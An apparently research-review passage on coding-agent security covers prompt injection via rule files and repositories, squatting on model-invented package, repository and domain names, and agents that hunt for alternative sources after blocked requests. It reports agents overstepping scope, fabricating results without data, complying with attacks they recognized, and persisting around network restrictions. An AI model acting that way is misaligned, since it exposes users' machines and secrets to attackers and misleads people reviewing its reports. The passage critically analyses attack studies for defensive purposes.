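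Newer or more capable models are not reliably safer. The poisoned projects, when replayed in DeepSeek's harness, succeeded 61.4% of the time against V4-Pro and 53.6% against the smaller V4-Flash. But they succeeded less often against GLM-5.3 (28.4%) than against its predecessor, GLM-5.2 (55.7%). In the study of rule files, models that were better at programming were more likely to import the lookalike. GPT-5.5 did so in 98% of tasks that called for pandas, a package for handling tables of data, but only 39% of those that called for NumPy.

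The kind of attack may partly explain this. A better model follows an instruction file more faithfully, which helps an attacker who has altered the file. Planted code contains no instructions, and a better model should be more likely to spot it. An agent could improve on one test and get worse on the other. Training models to resist planted text complicates this further, and tests of that training need separate treatment.

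Permissions also matter, but these tests hardly vary them. In both Zhu and colleagues' tests and the tests with altered rule files, the agent could act without asking for approval. Approval prompts would presumably stop some attacks, though people approve most requests. These headline rates don't apply to an agent that has no secrets or can contact only a few approved domains.

### How to read an attack success rate

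Two studies can report very different rates for similar behavior because they count different things. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) asked OpenCode with the model gpt-oss-120b to explain 100 code repositories and counted an attack as successful if a harmless planted script ran. Such a success shows that the agent was tricked into running the script, but to steal anything, an attacker's script would also have to find something valuable and send it out. The table compares the measures in the other main tests.

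| Test | What counted as success | Tries per case | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Any request reached the attacker's server | One | 88% |
| *Package Hallucination Attacks* | The agent's code imported the lookalike package | One, with text tuned in advance | 79% |
| Yang and colleagues | Secrets arrived in a mailbox | Up to 12 | 56% |
| Zhu and colleagues | The secret reached a mock server | One | 9% to 46%, by task |
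| Zhao and colleagues | The planted content affected the run and the attacker's goal was achieved | One | 11% to 30%, by model |

Even within a single set of runs, the result can depend on what is measured. In the study of altered rule files, researchers examined 87 runs of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 in which the altered file called for the NumPy lookalike. The final code imported the lookalike in 27 runs. In another 33, the agent first wrote code that imported it, but went back to the real NumPy when the import failed because the package was not yet installed. The agent refused out of suspicion in 16 runs and silently ignored the instruction in 11.

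The attack succeeded in 27 of 87 runs (31%) counting only the finished code, or 60 (69%) counting every attempt. The 69% figure is a better guide to whether the model resists such instructions, while the 31% figure is better for estimating harm. However, the 33 runs that account for the difference came close to causing harm, since a single install command would have fetched the package. In three of the 27 successful attacks, the agent recognized the planted text as an attack but still complied.

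An overall rate also depends on the mix of cases. GPT-5.3-Codex had an overall rate of 27.2% in *LivePI*, where 150 of the 169 cases used email, local documents or web pages. Weighting the five kinds of location equally would raise its rate to 50.8%. Neither figure can be taken as the true rate, because nobody knows how often an agent meets each kind of attack in practice.

Small samples are another problem. Four successes out of four repository links are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%, so Zhao and colleagues rightly treat the result as a sign of a serious weakness and not as a precise estimate. *Beyond the Payload* reports 1,920 runs, but they covered only 20 projects and tested each combination once, so the results might change with other projects or on a second try.

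### How often agents meet planted text

The greatest limitation of these experiments is that the researchers supply the attack, so the results don't measure how often an agent comes across planted text or code in ordinary work. The results would be the same whether one project in 1,000 was poisoned or one in a million. That frequency is the first factor in the formula for theft.

Agents also don't open projects at random. Zhu and colleagues chose popular projects, such as React and Requests, whose many users might discover a poisoned version quickly. A developer trying out an obscure tool has less protection because fewer people use it. To estimate the real risk, researchers would need counts of planted text on the web, which they have begun to collect, and records of which pages and projects agents visit.

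## Measurements of package, repository and domain names that nobody owns

An agent can reach an attacker without reading any planted text if it requests a name that a model made up (a hallucination) or that outdated documentation still mentions. The request fails if nobody owns the name, but it is dangerous if someone has registered the name expecting others to request it by mistake, a practice called squatting.

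The risk therefore depends on how often agents request such names and how many of them attackers have claimed. Researchers can measure the requests in a laboratory, but they have to check real registries and domains to count the names attackers have claimed.

### Invented package names

In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions, according to Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. The models recommended packages that did not exist, and they repeated some of the invented names. An attacker who registers an invented name gains nothing if a model never produces it again. Lanyado published a harmless package under one of the repeated names, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

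Models probably did not cause all of those downloads. People could also have guessed the invented name, because it closely resembled the correct name for a real tool. Automated systems also download packages to inspect them. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes a security test in which Claude found a document telling developers to install a package that was missing from PyPI. Claude registered the name on the real PyPI and uploaded malicious code. Fifteen real systems downloaded the package in about an hour, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs PyPI packages to analyze them.

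Spracklen and colleagues (2025) studied invented names on a larger scale. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) reports their main result, that 19.7% of the packages models named were invented. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is a poor guide to how often current agents make this mistake.

Churchill also reports a near miss at the software company Softjourn. A coding agent recommended a package with an invented name, which an attacker had already registered and filled with malicious code. Softjourn requires its engineers to check such recommendations by hand, and the engineer found that the repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads, so did not install the package. This is a single second-hand account, but it shows the added risk when an agent can run its own install commands, because it may install a package before anyone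 checks it. In Lanyado's time, a person usually had to copy the model's suggestion into a terminal and could look it up first.

### Repositories under the wrong owner

The address of a GitHub repository contains the owner's name and the project's name. Developers often remember only the project's name, so when they ask an agent to clone the repository, the agent has to supply the owner's. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models get the owner wrong and tested whether an attacker could exploit the mistake, an attack it calls HalluSquatting.

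The first test queried six models directly, without a harness, about GitHub projects. The projects included five created between 2013 and 2018 that were among the most popular on the site, and ten created in 2025 that were trending at the time. For the recent projects, the models gave the wrong owner 92% of the time. The paper gives the worst case as "up to 85%" in its abstract and up to 100% in its introduction. A maximum of 85% contradicts an average of 92%, unless the two figures describe different tests.

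Models have more trouble naming the owners of new projects because they learn names from training data, which doesn't include projects that appeared later. The owner's name is often obscure and unrelated to the project's, so the model has little basis for guessing it. Training a more capable model would not fix this by itself. An agent can avoid guessing by looking up the project before cloning it, so the error rate of a model tested alone may overstate that of an agent built on it.

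Many of the wrong addresses that a model guesses are also useless to an attacker, who can publish files only under an account they control. If the model names an existing owner, the request fails or fetches something that owner published. Spira and colleagues say only some of the wrong addresses were open to registration.

They then tested released products from start to finish. They put planted instructions in a repository at a wrong address, and asked each agent to clone the genuine project by name. Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, fetched the wrong repository in 7 of 20 runs when it used the model Sonnet 4.5. In 5 of those 7 runs it followed the instructions and ran the researchers' code. The overall success rate is the product of the two steps:

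7/20 × 5/7 = 5/20 = 25%

These are the factors P(reach) and P(act) from the formula for theft, measured with the attacker already in place. The table shows the results for six coding agents in the tests where the aim was to run code.

| Agent and model | Fetched the wrong repository | Ran the code after fetching | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
| Cursor, Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
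| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 11 | 45% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |

(For Cline, the paper prints the number of code runs as 9 of 20, which is a share of all runs. The table restates it to match the other rows.)

In 120 runs, the six agents fetched the wrong repository 72 times and ran its code 44 times. Agents that fetched it less often were not always less likely to run the code once they had it. Cursor CLI fetched it in almost every run but usually did not run the code, while Copilot Chat fetched it much less often but ran the code every time it did.

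With 20 runs per agent, the individual rates are very uncertain. Cursor's 25% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%, so most of the differences in the table could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for Windsurf's lead over Gemini CLI. Since each row pairs a different model with a different product, we can't tell from these results whether the model or the product was responsible.

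The 25% also applies only when the user asks for a recent project without giving its owner and an attacker already holds the address that the agent guesses. The paper's title refers to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that one person controls. Spira and colleagues argue that a single repository could infect many machines because different models make the same mistakes. That is plausible, but they did not measure how many ordinary users would request any one wrong address. The models they tested are also no longer current. Anthropic, for example, has since replaced Sonnet 4.5 with newer versions.

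General-purpose assistants did worse when the researchers asked them to install a skill by name. OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw fetched the attacker's skill in at least 8 of 10 runs, and overall attack success rates ranged from 40% to 100%. The 80% rate for OpenClaw with Opus 4.6 does not seem to be a count of complete attacks. The paper lists 8 successful fetches but 10 successes after fetching, so the figure is probably the product of the results of two separate tests.

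The type of planted instruction also mattered. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex followed instructions to misuse only the assistant's built-in tools in all ten runs, but followed instructions to run code in only four.

An invented package name may be more dangerous than an invented repository address, because a package's install script can run even if the model doesn't follow any instructions in the package. If Cursor had fetched a package with an install script in those 7 runs, and nothing had blocked the script, the attack's success rate would have been 35% instead of 25%.

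### Web addresses that models make up

Kaleli and Starov (2026), in *Phantom Squatting*, looked for invented names on the web as a whole. They work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Their system generated 685,339 prompts about 913 well-known brands and gave them to two small, inexpensive models released in April and June 2025. The answers contained 2.1 million different web addresses, which the researchers checked against threat databases and the Domain Name System:

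- **Known to be malicious:** 13,229 addresses (0.61%), about two-thirds of them linked to malware.
- **High risk:** 41,313 addresses (1.90%), including parked domains, which have an owner but no real website.
- **Nonexistent:** 809,455 addresses (37.28%).

An ordinary user would probably see much lower rates. The researchers wrote prompts to provoke errors, and they discarded any answer in which the model gave no address or said it didn't know. They also counted each address once, however often it appeared, so a model that gave the correct address a thousand times and a wrong one once would have a 50% error rate.

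Randomness explains only part of the errors. Operators can set how randomly a model chooses its next word. At the least random setting, 34.64% of the addresses did not exist, compared with 43.10% at the most random. The choice of model made a larger difference, with rates of 44.6% for one model and 27.5% for the other.

Unit 42 says that the nonexistent addresses correspond to about 250,000 domains that an attacker could register, but this figure doesn't match its own breakdown of the 809,455 addresses. About half were invented pages on real domains, and another 39.5% were invented subdomains, which are subdivisions of a domain that already has an owner. A stranger generally can't register either. Only 10.8%, or about 87,630 addresses, were on domains that nobody had registered, so there were at most about that many domains to claim. The 250,000 figure may include subdomains.

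Even 88,000 would be a lot, and some could matter to coding agents. Unit 42 gives the example of a developer who asks an assistant to set up notifications from an automated build system. If the model invents the address of a notification service and an attacker has registered it, the system will send build data there, possibly including secrets. Once the agent has written the address into the project's code, the data will be sent when someone runs the software, even if the agent never opened the address itself.

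The main real case in the study was a phishing site aimed at people, not at coding agents. Unit 42's system flagged the site's domain as at risk 23 days before someone registered it. The attacker had used an AI coding assistant to build the site, which the researchers named Montana Empire. In other cases, the system flagged the domain 18 to 51 days before anyone registered it.

The researchers treat this as evidence that attackers are exploiting the names that models invent. A simpler explanation is that attackers and models arrive at the same names independently, because a fraudster impersonating a brand looks for a name that customers will believe, and a model guessing the brand's address also produces believable names. With so many names on its watch list, Unit 42 would expect some matches even if no attacker had ever consulted a model. To show that attackers use models to find names,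 it would need evidence of how attackers chose their domains, or a comparison with equally believable names that models did not produce. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against malicious domains and recommends its products in the article, so it has an interest in a large estimate.

### Unclaimed names in companies' own instructions

An agent can also reach an unclaimed name without making a mistake. Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt, which gives language models a short guide to a website so they don't have to process every page. On a software company's site, it often includes installation instructions. The format is an informal convention, but in May 2026 Google added a check for it to Lighthouse, its website auditing tool.

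*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a field test, made public in August 2026, in which Alon Hertz and colleagues at the Israeli start-up Pandex scanned 6,214 live domains for these files. The domains belonged to defense contractors, large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies. They found 8,265 files, since many sites had both a short and a full version. On 120 sites, about 1.9% of the domains, a file pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered.

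Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports 8,565 files and 237 unclaimed references, roughly two for each affected site. The references included packages from six registries and subdomains that companies had abandoned on hosting services, where anyone can claim a free subdomain. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists several likely causes, such as typing errors, renamed packages and model-written documentation that nobody had checked.

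The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that, when run, contacted their server and recorded which programs had started the installation. The most detailed account of what followed is *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認* (三村, 2026), a report on a Japanese security news site. The first contact came within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company, and another such company followed within the hour. Over time the researchers received a few dozen more, including some from start-ups. The records showed that Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, had been involved.

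The researchers say they did not enter any of the networks or take data. They did not need to, because a package that can contact a server can usually do far more. Hertz told an interviewer that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them", and that the people supervising the agents don't question the docs either.

A separate test supports his explanation. 三村 reports that the researchers tried five combinations of model and settings in two command-line agents, giving them tasks that mentioned only a software vendor's name. In some cases the agent found the vendor's documentation by itself and installed the unregistered package, although the user had not asked for the file, the package or the website.

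An attacker had already exploited one such name. Clerk, which provides login services for other companies' software, gave agents instructions to run a tool by its short command name. If the genuine package is not installed, npm's program for running tools can look on the public registry for a package with that name. Someone unconnected with Clerk had registered a package under that name, with code that sent details of the installing machine to an outside server. Clerk has since changed its instructions to identify its own package explicitly.

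This case is important because it doesn't depend on the researchers' own packages. It also suggests that attackers had barely started to look for these names by August 2026, because the researchers found more than 237 that were still free and reported only one as malicious. They may have missed other malicious ones.

### What the call-backs prove

The call-backs are better evidence than Lanyado's downloads, because each one shows that a package ran, and the records can show what started it. However, it is unclear from the accounts how many of the few dozen call-backs came from coding agents, or how many different names were involved. A call-back within four minutes could have come from a scanner that checks every new package, like the one that installed Claude's package in the Sophos account. The process records rule out a scanner for the installations that an agent started, but not necessarily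 for the first one.

Even when an agent installed the package, it may not have found the name in llms.txt, because the same outdated instruction may appear in the company's ordinary documentation, a tutorial or a public repository. The researchers know which program ran the installation, but the published accounts do not show which page the agent had read.

Traffic data give a reason to doubt that llms.txt was always the source. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, cites a study of 137,210 domains by Ahrefs, a company that sells website analysis tools. Ahrefs found that 28% of the domains published an llms.txt file, but 97% of those files had no traffic in May 2026. Another analytics company, Semrush, monitored one site's server logs for two months and saw no visits from four well-known AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically.

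At typical rates, only three or four of the 120 sites in the field test would have had any visitors to the file in a month. The actual number was probably higher, because the test covered large companies, and an agent has more reason to read the installation guide for a widely used product than a similar file on a small shop's website. Ahrefs's figures also imply that more than a thousand such files did have visitors. A few dozen call-backs from a handful of names could therefore occur even if almost nobody reads most of these files.

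Crawlers are also a poor stand-in for coding agents, because a crawler collects pages in advance while an agent opens one when a task calls for it. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) argues that low crawler traffic therefore does not remove the risk, since a single agent reading the file at the wrong moment is enough. That is true for the company whose agent reads the file, but the amount of traffic still matters a great deal to everyone else because it determines how often such reads happen.

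Low traffic may even help to explain why the wrong names survive. If customers rarely follow an instruction, nobody complains when it fails. webhosting.today audited 736 hosting and infrastructure companies, found that 110 published the file, and concluded that none had a control that would notice a change to it. An outside audit can't see all of a company's internal monitoring, so "none" may be too strong. But it would not be surprising if companies gave little attention to a file that their own staff never read. (Attackers can also plant text in these files, which is a separate problem from an honest mistake.)

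Some llms.txt files have no real company behind them. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* found that 2.54% of the files it examined were on parked domains that advertised themselves to agents. That would be nearly 15,000 files, since its figures imply a collection of about 584,000. Most are probably harmless attempts to attract visitors or sell the domain, but whoever buys one of these domains gains control of a file that agents may read as instructions.

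### Comparing the laboratory and the field

Like the experiments with planted instructions, the laboratory studies give rates but can't show how often the situation arises in ordinary work. The field test shows that real companies' machines installed packages from names that had been unclaimed shortly before, but it can't give a rate because it has no record of the agents that read the same instructions and installed nothing. The few dozen call-backs could have come from nearly every agent that saw the names or from one in a thousand.

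| Source | What the researchers counted | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lanyado, as told by Willison | 30,000 downloads of one package | Who or what downloaded it |
| Spira and colleagues | Code ran in 20% to 65% of runs on coding agents | How often users make such a request |
| Unit 42 | 37% of invented or real addresses did not exist | How often models give each address in ordinary use |
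| Hertz and colleagues, as told by Schneier | A few dozen call-backs | How many agents saw the names and did nothing |

Multiplying figures from different rows would give a misleading estimate of the overall risk. The 25% for Cursor is for a repository whose owner the model had to guess, whereas companies had spelled out the names of Hertz's packages. The agents in the field test may have been far more likely to proceed, because their instructions came from the vendor's own website. An agent could also have used the package without encountering any planted text that might have aroused suspicion.

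The two kinds of error may also change differently as agents improve. An agent that searches for a project before cloning it will guess fewer names, but one that reads and follows documentation more carefully will be at least as exposed to outdated instructions. In the Clerk case, an agent that copied the instruction exactly could have installed malware.

Checking that a name exists does not solve either problem, because the check fails only until an attacker claims the name. After that, the package or page exists and the check succeeds. The agent would have to find out whether the name belongs to the organization it expects, for example by comparing it with the vendor's official account on the registry. That is harder to automate, and one would normally consult the vendor's own documentation to settle the question.

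A better field study would record how many agents read an instruction as well as how many follow it. A company could do this on its own site by adding an instruction to install a harmless test package to its documentation, then comparing the number of installations with the number of agent visits. It could vary the instruction's wording or the package's apparent age to learn what stops agents from installing it. This would also avoid running a test on other companies' computers without their permission.

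### Why reputation filters miss new names

Companies often try to block malicious domains with filters that rely on reputation. These include blocklists of addresses reported for past abuse, threat feeds of domains that researchers have seen in current attacks, and systems that score a domain on its behavior over time. All of them depend on a domain's history. As Unit 42 explains, a domain that an attacker registered an hour ago has none, so the filter has no basis for blocking it.

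The filter can start blocking the site once people report it, but that may be too late. In the cases Unit 42 observed, malicious content appeared within hours of registration, and the attacker behind Montana Empire had the phishing site ready on a server before registering the domain. Attackers can also delay detection by showing harmless pages to programs that inspect new sites, or by putting the content behind a test that only people are meant to pass.

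Unit 42's data give a rough idea of how much a filter could miss. Threat databases listed 13,229 of the addresses as malicious. Another 87,630, more than six times as many, were on domains that anyone could register. Most of those domains will probably never be registered, and requests to them will do no harm. But if an attacker registers one, a filter that judges domains by their history will initially treat it like any other new website.

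A stricter filter could block every recently registered domain. This would stop many squatters but would also block legitimate new sites. It might not stop someone who takes over a lapsed domain, which could have years of legitimate history under its former owner. The filter would block such a domain only if it measured the domain's age from the change of ownership.

A domain filter can't detect that a stranger created a package or repository yesterday. It checks only the domain, and npm, PyPI and GitHub have excellent reputations and are often on the approved list. Registries and security tools can look for names that closely resemble popular ones, which helps against misspellings. Churchill points out that this does not work for a wholly invented name, because there is no genuine package for it to resemble.

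A package's age and download count are more useful signals, and they alerted the engineer at Softjourn. Some package managers can enforce a waiting period before installing newly published packages. These checks are also imperfect, since an attacker can register a name and wait, and repeated downloads by scanners can make an unused package look popular.

An affected company can sometimes remove the danger by correcting its documentation or registering the missing name. The field test found about two unclaimed references on each affected site, so most companies could do this cheaply. This works much less well against names that models invent, because a company would have to register every plausible variation of its name and products, and the next model might still invent another.

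## What agents do when a request fails

Requests for domains that nobody has registered usually fail, and so do many requests for ordinary sites that have moved, gone down or been left off a company's allowlist. A failed request does no harm by itself, but an agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task may end up at a less trustworthy source.

### From an error to an unknown source

Suppose a developer asks an agent to run a project's tests, which need a data file that has disappeared from its usual address. The agent can stop and report the problem, or try the same address again. It can also guess a newer address, look for a mirror (a copy on another server), search the web, or follow the error message's advice. If it looks elsewhere, where it goes next may depend on a search engine, a stranger's forum post or the model's memory, which may supply a made-up name.

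Each new source an agent tries adds to P(reach) in the formula for theft, and later sources are probably more likely to be hostile. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the official site has a 0.001% chance of being hostile, a mirror 0.1% and an obscure search result 1%. An agent that tries all three has about a 1.1% chance of reaching something hostile, and nearly all of that comes from the search result.

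Even when no attacker is steering it, an agent has a reason to keep trying other sources, because each one improves its chances of finishing the task, and the user has rarely said which sources to avoid. Benchmarks can encourage this behaviour too. *SNARE* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their instructions, points out that tests of task completion credit any finished run, whatever the agent did along the way. An agent would not behave this way if its model also cared enough about where its files come from to stop in time.

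Some evidence suggests that models often don't stop. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports high rates of "blind goal-directedness" in nine leading models across 90 computer tasks. The term means pursuing a goal whether or not it is feasible or safe. In *SNARE*, coding agents did something outside the scope of a harmless request in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. The researchers' system steered the runs towards whichever scenarios caused the most trouble, so this is not the rate in ordinary work.

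Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated what it was authorized to do. When they removed that statement from the same scenarios, it overstepped in 17.1% of them. Developers who ask an agent to get a project running seldom list the websites it may use.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how failures affect a model's choice of tools. They wrote 544 simulated scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. The narrow tools failed with temporary faults, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios. It switched to a powerful tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35, although the third narrow tool was still available. The result suggests that models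 become less careful as failures accumulate, though the study tested the use of powerful tools, not malicious sources.

### Agents behind a network block

The most detailed record of how coding agents respond to blocked requests comes from Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, adds security restrictions to 89 command-line tasks from an existing test called Terminal-Bench. They ran 12 pairs of model and harness, including Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and gave each pair three tries at every task in each of three settings:

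- **Open:** the agent had administrator rights and unrestricted network access.
- **No administrator rights:** the network stayed open.
- **Strictest:** the agent also faced a mostly read-only file system and an allowlist of 205 domains.

The researchers adapted the default allowlist for Claude Code on the web, which includes GitHub, npm and PyPI. They didn't tell the agents about any restriction, and a request to a blocked domain returned a standard "forbidden" error.

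The official solutions to 36 of the tasks download files from a total of 30 domains, 21 of which were not on the list. In all but one task, however, an agent could get an equivalent file from an allowed site, so looking elsewhere was often the right thing to do.

The researchers counted denials in the 2,051 runs that used the strictest setting and had complete transcripts. The 500 runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 network denials, while the 283 that hit a privilege block averaged 1.4 privilege denials. One likely reason is that being denied permission to change a protected file looks final, whereas a network error could be temporary.

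The researchers estimate that 62% of the 5,250 network denials were repeat attempts to reach a destination already blocked in the same run. Some of these repeats may not have been the model's decision, since package installers retry failed downloads automatically. The other 38% work out to about four different blocked destinations for each run that hit a network block. For security, that figure matters more than the average of 10.5 denials in those runs, because contacting the same server again adds little exposure. Both averages also hide a lot of variation, as five tasks produced just over half of the denials.

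The table shows how the runs ended on the 82 tasks that Davidovich and colleagues confirmed were still possible in the strictest setting.

| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Early stops rose by only about nine runs in 2,952. The researchers conclude that agents do not give up more often under restrictions, but they count a run as an early stop only if it failed and was among the shortest tenth for that task. An agent that tried for a while and then honestly reported that it could not get a file would count as having a wrong solution. The figures show that agents rarely quit at the first obstacle, but not how often they eventually stop and ask for help.

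### What the workarounds looked like

To find out what the agents were doing, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex 100 times on each of two tasks in the strictest setting and read all 200 transcripts. One task was to build CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, and the other was to train an image classifier on a standard dataset.

On both tasks, the median cost of a run was roughly triple that in the open setting. The researchers attribute 97% of the increase to workarounds, in which the agent gave up on the blocked route and either built the tools it needed from source code or found substitute data. The workarounds kept the success rate at 84% on the compiler task. On the image task, the success rate fell from 90% to 29%, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

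The search for sources is clearer in another task, which required an add-on for R, a programming language for statistics. In 31 of 36 runs, the main download site returned the "forbidden" error, and the agents tried more mirrors until they found the package in an approved software repository. This was a good outcome, and a careful developer might have done the same. But the agents were trying one server after another and had not checked that the repository was safe. It was safe because the researchers had restricted the agents' choice.

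Some agents answered without the data. One task asked for the number of tokens in a dataset that was available only from a blocked site. In 13 runs the agent still submitted the exact number, and the automatic checker accepted it. In the run the researchers describe, the agent never obtained the dataset, so the model may have remembered the answer from its training. Answering without the data avoids contact with an unknown server, but a user could not rely on the answer.

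The way an error reaches the model may influence which of these things it does. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a small test with two Qwen3 models that had no permission to use a data service. With a software layer that changed how the error was delivered, the agents made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the layer, one model averaged 7.7 requests and made up a result in a third of its runs, while the other averaged 3.8 requests and made up a result in half. These rates are unreliable because each model had only six tasks, but a clear error could be a simple way to stop an agent from looking for alternatives.

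### What restriction costs

Every pair in Boundary-Bench had a lower success rate and cost more to run in the strictest setting. On the full set of 89 tasks, the success rate fell by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 points (Claude Sonnet 5). Costs rose by between 16% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 167% (Grok 4.5), by far the largest increase.

These figures probably overstate how much the allowlist reduced success. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible in the strictest setting, and without them the drop in success ranges from 2.4 to 13.5 points. That setting also combined the allowlist with a read-only file system and the loss of administrator rights. In the table above, success fell by 7.4 points in total, 5.6 of which were lost when the agents' administrator rights were removed and the network was still open. Adding the allowlist and the read-only file system lowered success by only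 another 1.8 points, although they might have lowered it more if the agents had still had administrator rights.

The seven impossible tasks are a good test of whether an agent stops when it can't succeed. The paper gives each pair's spending with and without these tasks, and the difference is the amount spent on them. For Grok 4.5, that amount rose from $1.28 in the open setting to $47.85 in the strictest one, which accounts for 60% of its total increase in spending. GPT-5.6 Luna's spending on the same tasks rose from $0.74 to $1.78. Six of the seven were impossible because they required changes to protected parts of the system, so most of Grok's persistence probably didn't involve searching for new websites. Still, an agent that spends 37 times as much in the strictest setting on tasks it can't complete is unlikely to stop at the first failed download.

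### No malicious sources in the test

Davidovich and colleagues studied the downsides of restrictions, not their security benefits. They planted no hostile mirrors or packages, and they do not report whether any blocked destination was malicious. Many of the alternative routes were legitimate, and some were the only way to do the task.

The workarounds show how a restriction could lead an agent to use a less reliable copy. To prove the tasks were still possible, the researchers wrote their own solutions for 32 of them. One replaced a language model's files, normally downloaded from a blocked site, with copies from GitHub. Another got the standard set of pictures from GitHub. Anyone can publish a file on GitHub, so the researchers made sure their copies were identical to the originals.

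An agent would need to do the same, but that can be difficult when the original site is blocked. To check a copy, the agent needs a trusted fingerprint of the original, which is often published on that same site. The paper does not report how often the agents checked their substitutes.

### When the attacker writes the error message

An attacker can also cause the error and supply the fix. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated this in June for 0DIN, Mozilla's program for finding flaws in AI systems. They made a repository with no malicious code and asked Claude Code to get the project running. The software failed to start and displayed an error naming a setup command. Claude Code ran the command, which fetched the attacker's code from outside the repository and executed it. The attacker then had remote control of the machine with the developer's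 permissions, while the developer saw only ordinary setup messages.

The demonstration shows that routine error recovery can end with an attacker in control. It is weaker evidence that the error caused the agent to run the command, because the project's setup notes also listed the command as a required step. An agent that followed the notes in order would have run it without seeing the error. Hall and Engelbrecht do not say how many times they tried the attack or how often it failed.

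Agents can refuse to follow advice in error messages. In one controlled test in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, an error told the agent to install a package that the project's documentation did not mention. All nine combinations of model and harness refused in all ten runs each. But when the README named an unknown outside registry, only three combinations caught the problem every time, and the other six installed from the registry every time.

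These results are compatible because agents seem to look for confirmation before they follow an error message, but accept it even from the same untrusted project. In the controlled test, the agents noticed that the suggested package appeared in neither the README nor the list of dependencies, and that the project already contained the component the package was supposed to supply. In 0DIN's demonstration, the setup notes agreed with the error, but the attacker had written both. The controlled test covered only one kind of error, and it doesn't show whether the agents would have been as careful after several failed repairs.

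### Harmless requests that end badly

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user asks for something harmless and the danger appears only while the agent is working. They wrote 300 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen. Some tasks led to a fake login page or a malicious script, while others ended in harms that have little to do with websites, such as forwarding an abusive message.

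Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus did on 48.0%, while the open models all exceeded 90%. Opus did something harmful at least once on 144 tasks and all three times on 89 of them, so between 36% and 42% of its runs were harmful. Both Claude models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In the 13 tasks where a software project contained a harmful setup script, both models read the README and ran the script without opening it. Opus sometimes inspected suspicious files that arrived by email, but it did not inspect scripts inside a professional-looking project.

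When the Claude models refused a task, they nearly always did so at the first step. An agent looking for a replacement download may be dozens of steps into its work, well past the point where these models usually refused. However, Ding and colleagues planted the dangers themselves and did not study how agents recover from failed requests. Their results show that agents can continue past a danger, but they do not show that failed requests lead agents to one.

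### How much persistence is useful?

A coding agent would be nearly useless if it stopped at every error or needed a developer to approve every new attempt. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. The agent responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

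OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a long-running model's persistence makes it useful but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model until it had added safeguards.

Both readings of persistence are right, but they don't apply equally at every stage of a task. *Failure as a Process* found that once a recovery had gone on longer than successful ones typically do, further repairs rarely helped. The risk from each new source probably rises as the search continues, because an agent tends to try the obvious official sites first. If so, a harness that made the agent stop and ask after a few failed sources would lose little finished work and avoid the most dangerous part of the search. No one seems to have tested this rule.

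Some kinds of recovery are riskier than others. An agent that fixes a typing error in its own code contacts nobody. One that builds a tool from source code it already has adds little risk, though it may spend a lot of money. The exposure comes from recoveries that bring in a new server, package or author. A harness could let an agent retry freely but require approval before it uses a source that the project does not name.

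### How often does persistence reach a malicious source?

No published study appears to measure whether a failed request leads agents to malicious domains. Boundary-Bench recorded agents persisting after a failure but included no hostile sources, while 0DIN and Ding and colleagues supplied the hostile sources themselves. The tests of overstepping and of powerful tools measured other behavior.

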